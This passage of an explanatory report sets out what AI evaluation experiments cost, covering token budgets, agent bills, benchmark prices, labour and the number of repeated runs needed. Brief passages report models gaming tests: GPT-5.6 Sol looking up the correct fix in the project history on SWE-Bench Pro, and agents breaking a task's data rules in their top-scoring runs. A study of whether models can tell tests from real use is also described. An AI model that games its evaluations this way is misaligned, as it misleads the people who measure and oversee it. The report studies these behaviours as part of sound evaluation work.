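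The limit of 2,000 tokens is a bigger concern because it may have changed the results. In trial runs in English, one large model, Qwen3-235B, solved 93% of the easiest problems, 3% of the next level and none of the two hardest levels. Another, gpt-oss-120b, scored worse overall when the researchers raised its reasoning effort. Both results would be expected if the models ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Hämmerl and colleagues also found that larger models did better with shorter reasoning, but with such a low limit it is hard to tell whether short reasoning reflected skill or just allowed the models to finish. A limit of 20,000 tokens could have raised the cost to about $9,600, but it would have made the hard problems a fairer test.

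For some experiments, input is the main expense. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell a test from real use. They showed a model the full record of a conversation and asked, for example, whether the conversation looked like part of a benchmark. The reply was about 200 tokens long, but the record could include an agent's whole coding session. Suppose a record has 10,000 tokens, and the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading the record costs 3 cents and writing the reply costs 0.3 cents. Leaving out input, as the puzzle budget does, would miss about nine-tenths of the bill.

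Li and colleagues put the cost of repeating their experiments at $2,627. At list price it would be $4,369, but many providers charge half as much for batch requests, which they process when they have spare capacity. The $2,627 figure assumes batch requests for Anthropic's models only, and using them for every model would lower the cost to $2,184. Li and colleagues did not count savings from caching, where the provider charges less for input it has recently processed. They estimate that caching would cut the input cost of Anthropic's models by 30–40% when they ask several questions about the same conversation.

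Li and colleagues' largest listed expense was a side check, which cost $1,968 at list price, compared with $1,763 for their main comparison of models and benchmarks. Models recognize one another's writing style to some extent, so the source of a conversation can distort the scores. The check tested an earlier proposal to have the model under test rewrite the last part of each conversation, and found that this did not remove the distortion. It was probably worth the money, since other groups might have relied on the remedy, but a budget based only on the main comparison would have left it out.

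Experiments on agents are at the top of the cost range. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts a proof of a research-level mathematics problem, then searches it for gaps and tries to repair them over several rounds. A run on ten problems cost $1,850, or $185 per problem, and mathematicians accepted eight of the proofs. A separate run with a higher budget cost $3,571 and also produced eight accepted proofs. On the same problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced three accepted proofs for $117.

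The whole project used about $50,000 of API access, so the run with the best-known result accounts for less than 4% of the total. Much of the rest probably paid for tests of why the system succeeds. Zhao and colleagues weakened or removed one part at a time and ran each version on 30 problems, with a limit of $100 per problem, so one version could cost up to $3,000. They tested more than a dozen versions and ran six of the configurations three times. Those comparisons are more useful than the headline score for understanding how these systems reason, but they also cost more.

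### Pilot runs, failures and rented computers

A published model bill often covers only the runs that produced the published results, and not the trial runs before them.

Such preparation can take half the model bill under the method that Li and colleagues recommend to other researchers. They test 20 candidate questions on a fifth of the conversations, choose up to five, and ask those about each of the remaining conversations. For every 100 conversations, choosing the questions takes 20 × 20 = 400 calls, and the measuring takes 80 × 5 = 400 calls if they choose five. In their own study, testing the candidate questions cost $4,642 at list price, slightly more than all the other experiments together. They list this separately from the $2,627, so a reader who takes only the lower figure would badly underestimate the cost of the work.

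Some calls also fail. Chun and Elkins planned 17,280 calls in their main experiment and lost 4% of them to malformed replies and technical errors. For one open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, the loss was 18.5%. Their itemized bill counts only the usable replies. At their prices, leaving out the failed calls makes no practical difference, but a failed agent run can waste many dollars.

Experiments on a model's internal workings, or on models that no provider offers cheaply, need rented or shared computers. Rodionov and colleagues estimate that they used up to 1,000 hours on A100s, a type of graphics processor common in AI research. This is an upper limit because it includes failed runs and exploratory work that they did not publish. If an A100 costs $2 an hour to rent, those hours would cost up to $2,000, about eleven times their bill for the science questions. They also retrained a small open-weight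 model, which took about a day on eight newer H100 processors.

A prudent budget for the Tower of Hanoi study sets aside as much for pilots and failures as for the final runs, which doubles the model bill from $750 to $1,500. The study needs no special computers, and a simulator can check the moves for almost nothing.

### When people cost more than tokens

This budget assumes that a researcher costs an employer $100,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, and works 2,000 hours, so an hour of work costs $50 and a week costs $2,000. The $100,000 is a round number to keep the arithmetic simple. A doctoral student may cost much less and an experienced engineer much more.

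If one person takes six weeks to prepare the puzzle study, run it, read a sample of the transcripts and write up the results, labour costs $12,000. Model use adds $1,500, bringing the total to $13,500, of which labour is 89%. Labour's share falls to 71% if every attempt runs to 64,000 tokens, and rises to 99% with open-weight models at $4. Reusing someone else's code might cut the work to two weeks, but labour would still cost $4,000, compared with $1,500 for the models.

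The next table converts the published bills into hours of work at the same assumed rate.

| Experiment | Model bill | Main reason for the cost | Staff time for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stories, main experiment | $5.35 | Many calls, but short and cheap | 6 minutes |
| Science questions with irrelevant material | about $180 | Long reasoning | 3.6 hours |
| Mathematics in 22 languages | $962 (estimate) | Number of languages, price of commercial models | 19 hours |
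| Noticing evaluation, repeat of the experiments | $2,627 | Long input | 53 hours |
| Research-mathematics agents, whole project | about $50,000 | Many rounds and many versions of the system | 1,000 hours |

It is very unlikely that anyone designed, ran and wrote up any of the first four studies in the time shown. Chun and Elkins conclude from their $5.35 bill that careful evaluation does not need a large computing budget. They are right about computing, but the bill leaves out the work of writing rules and cases for three professional settings, matching the length of the emotional and neutral texts, and checking the correct decision in every case.

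The multilingual study needed even more labour. Native speakers, most of them with doctoral-level training in mathematics or computer science, checked 500 translated problems in each of 18 languages, or 9,000 in all. At three minutes each, checking them all once would take 450 hours and cost $22,500 at the assumed rate. Hämmerl and colleagues report $75 for the machine translations and an estimated $962 for running 13 of the 27 models they tested, but they don't give a cost for the checking.

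Expert grading can cost more than the work it grades. Zhao and colleagues had at least three mathematicians assess the proofs for each problem. They paid them local professional rates by the hour, but did not publish the amount. Five systems attempted the ten problems in the $1,850 run, so the panel had to make at least 150 assessments. If each took two hours at $50 an hour, the grading would have cost at least $15,000, and research mathematicians may well charge more. A proof-checking program such as Lean can replace some of this grading, but it works only on proofs written in a formal language. Zhao and colleagues used it for another set of problems.

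Model use costs more than labour once a team spends more than about $2,000 on it for each week that one person works. The six-week puzzle study would reach that point at 12,000 attempts, 16 times the number originally planned. A study using agents at $185 per problem would reach it at 11 problems a week. But the $50,000 that Zhao and colleagues spent on API access would pay for only 25 weeks of one researcher's time at the assumed rate. Their paper has five authors, so labour cost more than the models if each author worked on it for more than five weeks.

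This limits how much free access can help a small team. If a company gave the puzzle researchers all the model use they needed, they would save $1,500 but still need $12,000.

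## How much do longer thinking, tools and newer models add?

The $750 budget for the puzzle study is based on 20,000 tokens per attempt, no tools, and a price of $50 per million output tokens for every model. Changing any of these can change the bill a great deal. One recent frontier model wrote eleven times as much at its highest effort setting as at its lowest. An agent that works through a task with tools can cost several dollars, while a single answer costs cents. Several flagship models released in 2026 cost more to test than the models they replaced, even though the price of matching an older model's results keeps falling quickly.

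### Longer thinking

When a reasoning model answers a question in one go, thinking makes up a median of 94.7% of the cost, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). The effort setting therefore controls most of the cost.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same collection of tests on many models, measured how the setting affects Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026. At the lowest of its five settings, the model wrote 13.1 million output tokens across the tests and scored 58 on the company's Intelligence Index. At the highest, it wrote 143.7 million and scored 66. The 8 extra points took 130.6 million more tokens, or about 16.3 million per point. At the list price of $50 per million output tokens, each extra point cost about $816.

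The last point, from 65 to 66, added $1.04 per task, far more than the earlier points. The second-highest setting scored 65 at $2.72 per task, so the seven points before that cost at most 39 cents each on average. On a later version of the index with harder tests, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives scores of 38, 43, 47, 50 and 49 from the lowest setting to the highest. The one-point drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the final step helped.

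In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort settings on two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, more thinking could not have improved the result, but the highest setting still cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, so the models were not saving their effort for harder problems.

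Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent works by typing commands into a computer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort but 73 at the next higher setting, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Sun and colleagues could afford only one run of each agent task, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as chance would produce. The losses are therefore weak evidence that extra thinking does harm, but they show that a small difference between two settings means little.

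Their most useful finding for people who study reasoning comes from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on repairing real software. The test environment included the project's history, which could contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of more thinking therefore came from looking up the repair more often.

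Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest setting and moving up only when a checker rejects the answer. This did at least as well as always using the highest setting, and cost less for most of the commercial models. It is good advice for getting a job done, but it doesn't work for an experiment that compares settings, because the higher settings would get only the problems a model had already failed, and those problems would get extra attempts. A team that wants to know what thinking adds has to run every problem at every setting and pay for every run.

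A few answers can also account for much of the bill. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the 30 questions of the 2026 AIME mathematics competition once each. The model answered all 30 correctly, at an average cost of 22 cents per question. The median was 10 cents, but one answer cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total, which raised the average. A pilot on five questions chosen at random would miss that question five times out of six.

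Moon also compared Claude Sonnet 5's answers to the same questions with effort set to high and with effort unset, which Anthropic's documentation treats as equivalent. Setting high effort explicitly cost 15% more per call, with no detectable change in accuracy. The explicit request always came first in the queue, so the cause is uncertain. Anyone repeating an experiment should still copy the original request exactly, leaving unset any settings it omitted.

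The contrast was greater when reasoning models were new. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis spent $109 running seven benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write out a chain of thought by default, and $2,767 running them with o1. The o1 runs cost about 25 times as much because o1 produced eight times as many tokens (more than 44 million, compared with about 5.5 million) and each token cost about three times as much.

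A December 2024 test of an early version of OpenAI's o3 cost even more. It used 100 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates more than once, most recently in December 2025, to $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. By those estimates, the larger run cost $456,000, and each extra percentage point cost about $38,000. People solved such puzzles for about $5 each.

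The more expensive of the two o3 runs made many more attempts, but the model did not think longer on each one. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so they don't show the effect of longer thinking, although they are often taken as an example of it. The dollar figures are hypothetical, since OpenAI released a different version of o3 and ARC Prize used the price of a later product, o3-pro.

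### How an agent's bill grows

A model keeps no memory of earlier calls, so at each step an agent's scaffold sends it the instructions, the tool descriptions, and the record so far, including every command and result. The model returns its next action. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record, and sends everything again. The researcher therefore pays for the model to process the first step again at every later step.

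If the record starts with s tokens and grows by d tokens per step, an agent that takes n steps reads

input tokens = n × s + d × n(n − 1)/2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the instructions and tools take 5,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000, half of which the model writes. The table uses prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

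| | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 480,000 | 1,760,000 |
| Output tokens | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost without caching | $5.80 | $19.60 |
| Cost with cached input at $1 per million | $1.97 | $4.71 |
| Cost with cached input at $0.25 per million | $1.65 | $3.46 |

Without caching, doubling the number of steps more than triples the bill. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens for ordinary input, $12.50 to store new input in the cache and $1 to read it again. The table applies those rates to the record above. Caching cuts the total by about two-thirds at 20 steps and three-quarters at 40.

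Anthropic charges the lower rate of $0.25 for Fable 5.1, down from $1 for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis estimates that this cut saves about $1.40 on an average task in its index. At a saving of 75 cents per million tokens, the model must have reread about 1.9 million cached tokens per task. The discount also depends on timing. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gives a storage time of five minutes for Claude Opus 5, so if an agent waits longer than that for a program to finish, rereading its record may cost the full price again.

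Longer thinking and tools add to each other's cost. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that moving from low to extra-high effort raised the average number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost per task from $0.27 to $1.24. Input accounted for nearly half of the added cost. The agent thought more at each step, took more steps, and reread a longer record each time. Much of the extra work was checking, which increased both on tasks the models solved and on tasks they failed.

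Turning thinking off can make an agent more expensive to run. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, made 21.5 calls per task with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, on tasks it solved either way. It cost 4.6 times as much with thinking off, because a little planning greatly reduced how much it read. Turning thinking off is usually the cheapest option for single answers, but a budget that assumes the same for agents could be badly wrong.

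The number of turns matters most on the longest tasks. On a test of office projects with thousands of source files, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 took an average of 76, 91 and 103 turns per task at its top three effort settings. If each turn adds the same amount to the record and the model rereads the whole record every turn, going from 76 turns to 103 increases the number of turns by 36% but the amount of reading by roughly 80%.

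### What agent benchmarks cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, has published unusually full accounts of its spending. It ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, using shared scaffolds and recording the costs in one place. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts, or $1.84 each. It ran each combination of model and benchmark only once, and repeated runs would multiply the cost.

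Costs vary enormously around the average. The table shows the lowest and highest costs on the leaderboard in April 2026 for running one agent on a whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 scientific tasks | $0.19 | $77 |
| TAU-bench Airline | airline customer service | $0.31 | $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing results from 45 papers | $2 | $510 |
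| SciCode | 338 scientific programming problems | $0.12 | $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | questions that need tools to answer | $7.80 | $2,829 |

Model prices explain much of this. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.40. The scaffold also affects the cost. In a separate $22,000 study that compared agent set-ups, the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. A figure for the cost of running GAIA is therefore of little use without the model, scaffold and token limit.

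PaperBench costs more than any other benchmark in the table. An agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours on a graphics processor for each. Running OpenAI's o1 as the agent costs about $400 per paper, and marking its work with a smaller model costs another $66. Including the computers, one evaluation costs roughly $9,500. Marking with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as the reproduction.

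OpenAI also made a version of PaperBench that doesn't run the code. It costs about $4,200, less than half as much as the full version, but it is an easier test because a program can look right and still fail to produce the paper's result.

Higher spending often doesn't improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, the scaffold Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while SeeAct with GPT-5 at medium effort cost $171 and completed 42%. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. The Mind2Web pair differed in both model and scaffold, so the scores don't show which was responsible for the wasted money. In the leaderboard's more direct comparison of effort settings, higher effort lowered accuracy in most cases.

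Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested two ways of using more compute with the same agent. The first was to make the agent keep working when it tried to stop. Accuracy usually improved at first, then levelled off or fell, and some agents got worse from the beginning. Agents sometimes got a task wrong that they would have got right with a shorter working history. The second was to have the agent make several attempts and then choose one. This raised the chance that at least one attempt was right, but the agents were poor at picking out the correct one.

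A researcher who has the answers can count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This is a fair way to study what the model can sometimes do, but an ordinary user without the answers would not get the same result.

Offering more tools did not reliably help either. In the same study, ten models worked first with tools chosen for each type of task, then with one large collection covering every type. GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 to 47.1. Among the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on web searches because it found useful tools meant for other tasks. Every tool description adds to the input at every step, so a longer list costs more even if the agent never uses the extra tools.

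### Newer models on the same tests

A fair comparison between generations of models has to use the same tests, but the tests keep changing. Fable 5.1 at its highest setting cost $3.76 per task in Artificial Analysis's figures of 1 September 2026 and $7.63 in its figures of 9 September, at the same list price. By the second date the index included harder agent tasks, because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with one on automating business work. Testers drop benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved, and the replacements tend to involve longer tasks, which raises the cost of testing even when no new model comes out.

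Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task by dividing the bill for the whole index by the number of tasks. The table compares models only where the company published both figures together, in four announcements including *Opus 5* and *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). All models are shown at their highest tested settings.

| Published in 2026 | Earlier model | Newer model | Rise in cost per task | Index score |
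|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Opus 4.8, $1.78 | Claude Fable 5, $3.25 | 83% | 56 to 60 |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8, $1.80 | Claude Opus 5, $2.03 | 13% | 56 to 61 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5, $3.14 | Claude Fable 5.1, $3.76 | 20% | 62 to 66 |
| 9 September | GPT-5.6 Sol, about $2.04 | GPT-6 Astra, $3.26 | about 60% | 47 to 53 |

Figures from different rows are not comparable. For example, Artificial Analysis put Fable 5's cost at $3.25 in June, $2.75 in July and $3.14 in September.

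The newer model cost more in every row, but for different reasons. Fable 5's tokens cost twice as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's prices for ordinary input and output but wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without its cheaper caching, it would have cost about $5.16 per task. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used fewer of them, so the total cost rose by much less than the price per token.

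Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list prices for ordinary input and output, and they tied at 53 on the September index. But Astra cost $3.26 per task and wrote 27,000 output tokens, while Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 and wrote 78,000. A budget based only on list prices would have missed this difference.

The same thing happened a year earlier, on an older version of the index. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 48 million tokens, about half of Gemini 3 Pro's 92 million. It still cost more to test, at $1,498 compared with $1,201, because each token was more expensive. GPT-5.1 wrote 81 million tokens and cost $859.

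Doubling a model's price doesn't necessarily double the cost of running a test. Artificial Analysis (2026) spent about $2,200 running Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with Fable 5, more than for any earlier model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, earlier Opus models had cost up to $1,974, so the increase was about 11%.

Some new models also cost less than the ones before them. Six weeks after Fable 5's release, Opus 5 matched its score at 26% less per task. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less. It is safest to budget for next year's best model to cost about as much as today's, with room for it to cost 50% more. Researchers' results may also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* already describes that September model as deprecated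 and suggests GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

### When a cheaper model costs more

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well list prices predict the cost of running reasoning models. They compared all 28 pairs of eight models on nine sets of tasks, which included mathematics, science questions, programming and visual puzzles. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. In a revised version with 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents, the share rose to 32%.

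Gemini 3 Flash has lower token prices than GPT-5.2 but can cost more to run because it uses more thinking tokens. A million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $3.50 with Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 with GPT-5.2, but the nine tasks cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2. On one question about lottery odds, both models reached the right answer by a similar method, but Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 thinking tokens to GPT-5.2's 461 and cost two and a half times as much.

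To test whether thinking was the cause, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if thinking tokens were free. The average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. This is good evidence that list prices mislead mainly because some models think much longer than others. The remaining reversals came from differences in question and visible answer length.

The largest gap in the study, 28-fold, calls for caution because Chen and colleagues imply that the less expensive model to run, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not using extended thinking. Haiku cost $7.84 on a broad multiple-choice exam, while Gemini 3 Flash cost $219.50 despite its lower list price. Between models that were using extended thinking, the gap reached about sixfold. The researchers also left accuracy out of the comparison, so a model that cost more than its price suggested may sometimes have given better answers.

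Even among newer, cheaper models, longer thinking can make the model with the lower token price cost more to run. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work from images, reports the cost of running 1,378 items. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $8.67 at $1.20 per million output tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cost $0.73 at $2.50 per million. The DeepSeek model averaged 4,903 thinking tokens per item, and the Gemini model used none.

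A pilot with the team's own questions is a much better guide to the final bill than a price list, but the bill remains uncertain. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same question to the same model, the number of thinking tokens varied by up to 9.7 times. Such differences partly average out over hundreds of questions, but they matter more in a small study of long agent tasks, where a few runs can use up the budget.

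### Why old results get cheaper and the frontier stays expensive

In 2025, Epoch AI compared models on six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. The fastest drops were the most recent, and Epoch AI doubted they would last.

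Those figures measure the price per token, which overstates the saving if a newer model needs more tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier analysis did not account for reasoning models, and gives a rough new estimate that the cost of reaching the same score falls 5 to 10 times per year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

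Companies can lower the price of old abilities in several ways. They train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation), and they train models to reason more briefly. Better software and newer chips make each token cheaper to produce. Competition also lowers prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) credits the arrival of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, with cutting the price of reasoning models from 83 times that of ordinary ones to about half within two quarters.

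Small models have become very cheap. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.50 per million output tokens, a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's price. Prices for frontier models have changed much less. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens at its release in 2023, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cost $50 in September 2026. Today's models also write far more for each answer, so asking a frontier model a hard question can cost more now than it did in 2023.

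Both trends can continue because companies keep releasing better models. Suppose a team spends $750 on the Tower of Hanoi study this year, and the price of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Next year, some model should match this year's scores for between $75 and $150, and a year later for between $7.50 and $30. But to find out whether the newest models still fail, the team has to test those models. If their prices and token use are the same as this year's, the study will cost $750 again. If puzzles with 12 disks have become easy, the team will need harder ones, with longer answers.

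For research on reasoning, the falling price helps more with questions about what AI can do at a given price than with questions about how a particular model works. The cheaper model that matches an old score is usually a different model and may reach the same answers in another way, so an experiment on it does not replicate the original. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. An exact repeat needs the original model, which its provider may no longer offer.

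On Epoch AI's estimate, a funder who waits a year could measure the same ability for a fifth to a tenth of the money, but the results would also come too late to warn anyone about what the models could do. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, expected thorough and timely testing of new reasoning models to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, while the abilities it measured would soon become cheap enough for many people to use.

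## How many repeats are needed, and what would a standing programme cost?

A score from one run on a small benchmark can easily be ten percentage points off the model's true success rate. On a test of 30 problems, ten runs per model is a sensible minimum, and telling two similar agents apart can take dozens of runs. Under the assumptions explained below, a programme that tested leading models every three months and ran each test eight times would cost about $4 million a year. About a third of that would pay for model use.

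### The margin of error in one run

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem of a certain kind, and researchers give it n such problems once each. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the score and the true success rate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that solves half of 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. With 1,000 problems it is about 1.6 points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the score, so for a score of 50% that range is about 32% to 68% with 30 problems and about 47% to 53% with 1,000. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many problems.

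The formula is misleading for scores near 0% or 100%. A perfect score on 30 problems gives a standard error of zero, yet a model that solves only 90% of such problems would get all 30 right about 4% of the time. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle would fail all 25 of Apple's attempts about 7% of the time, so a reported zero doesn't mean that the model can never solve the puzzle.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by giving nine small open-weight models three mathematics tests 20 times each. They changed only the random seed, the number that starts off a model's random choices. One test has 30 problems and another has 40, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The researchers put the standard deviation between runs at 5 to 15 points, but a later table in the paper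 shows about 3 to 9 points on the 30-problem test for models that solved between 28% and 53% of it. Even the lower figures are large enough to hide a small improvement. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the repeated tests they recommend, some published gains were not statistically significant. These included the 10–15% improvements that the developers of OpenRS, a set of models, had reported over the model they started from. But DeepScaleR kept its advantage over the same starting model, scoring 37.0% on the 30-problem test compared with 28.7%. These models are now far from the frontier, but tests of newer models also have a margin of error, because it depends on the number of problems and the success rate.

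Repeats on one machine can also miss part of the variation. The same model's score on the 30-problem test differed by up to 8 points between five computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. An outsider who uses a company's API can't control which machines run the model.

### More problems or more repeats?

Researchers can buy precision by adding problems or by asking the same ones again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Some problems are harder than others, which gives one source of variation, and a model's answers to the same problem differ, which gives another. If the model answers each of n problems K times, then

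variance of the score = (variance between problems + average variance within a problem / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. In an example from Miller, who works at Anthropic, the model's chance of success on each problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The variance between problems is then 1/12, and the average variance within a problem is 1/6. The table uses these variances.

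| Problems | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.0 point |

The two designs in the table with 300 answers would cost about the same, but the one with 300 different problems has half the error. Even unlimited repeats of the 30 problems would leave an error of 5.3 points, because repeats cannot show whether those 30 happened to be unusually easy.

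It makes sense to pay for repeats when the question is about particular problems. There is only one standard Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, so a team that wants a better estimate of how often a model solves it has to run the same puzzle more times. With 25 attempts and a 50% success rate, the standard error is 10 percentage points. Halving that takes 100 attempts per puzzle size, which would raise the model bill for the three-model study from $750 to $3,000. Repeats also make sense when problems are expensive to write.

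Adding new versions of an old problem reduces the standard error less than adding new problems does. On a test that asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points after allowing for the overlap between translations, compared with 0.86 when every translation counted as a separate question. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

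Comparing two models problem by problem on the same set makes the estimated difference between them more precise without extra runs, because models tend to find the same problems hard and this shared difficulty cancels out. In another of Miller's examples, pairing the answers this way reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to avoid extra runs, because this changes the behaviour under study and can even make scores vary more from problem to problem.

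### How much agents vary

A small early difference in an agent's output can affect everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same model on a software repair, both with randomness set to zero. The text was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run planned to search for a particular piece of code, while the other began with a broader look at the project. The first run put its repair in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

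One study tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two randomness settings, running each combination ten times on 500 repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same set-up ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. Reporting only the average leaves out this variation.

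The number of runs depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and the true difference between two agents is d, a common approximation is

runs of each agent ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. With the typical σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost of $1.84 per attempt, comparing two agents on 500 tasks would cost about $16,600 for a 2-point difference and $66,200 for a 1-point difference. A 10-point difference may show up in a single run of each agent.

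Some tasks need many more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the result on a million flights the agents had not seen. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than average scores did between pairings. With only three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that a reliable comparison of the agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

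Those repeats need not be expensive. In one case, a run cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another that used the same model, so 113 runs would cost about $9 or $210. But running an agent many times and reporting its best score can be worse than running it once. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend removing such runs before choosing the best result.

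Other recent studies have found the same problem with different tasks:

- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a lead of 0.054 in one run that shrank to 0.0035 with repeated runs, too small to distinguish from zero.
- *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model five times on 32 test cases. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.
- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents were much less consistent on an astronomy task than on its other tasks, so one fixed number of repeats may waste money on some tasks and fall short on others.

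In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times on two benchmarks covering general assistance and airline customer service. All the models, including the newest, were inconsistent in whether they succeeded on a given task, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Overall reliability, which also includes how well a model copes with reworded instructions and judges its own chance of success, improved only slightly over the period.

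Paying for more repeats does not fix a faulty test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline benchmark because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that answers correctly will be marked wrong on every run.

### Ways to save, and what they give up

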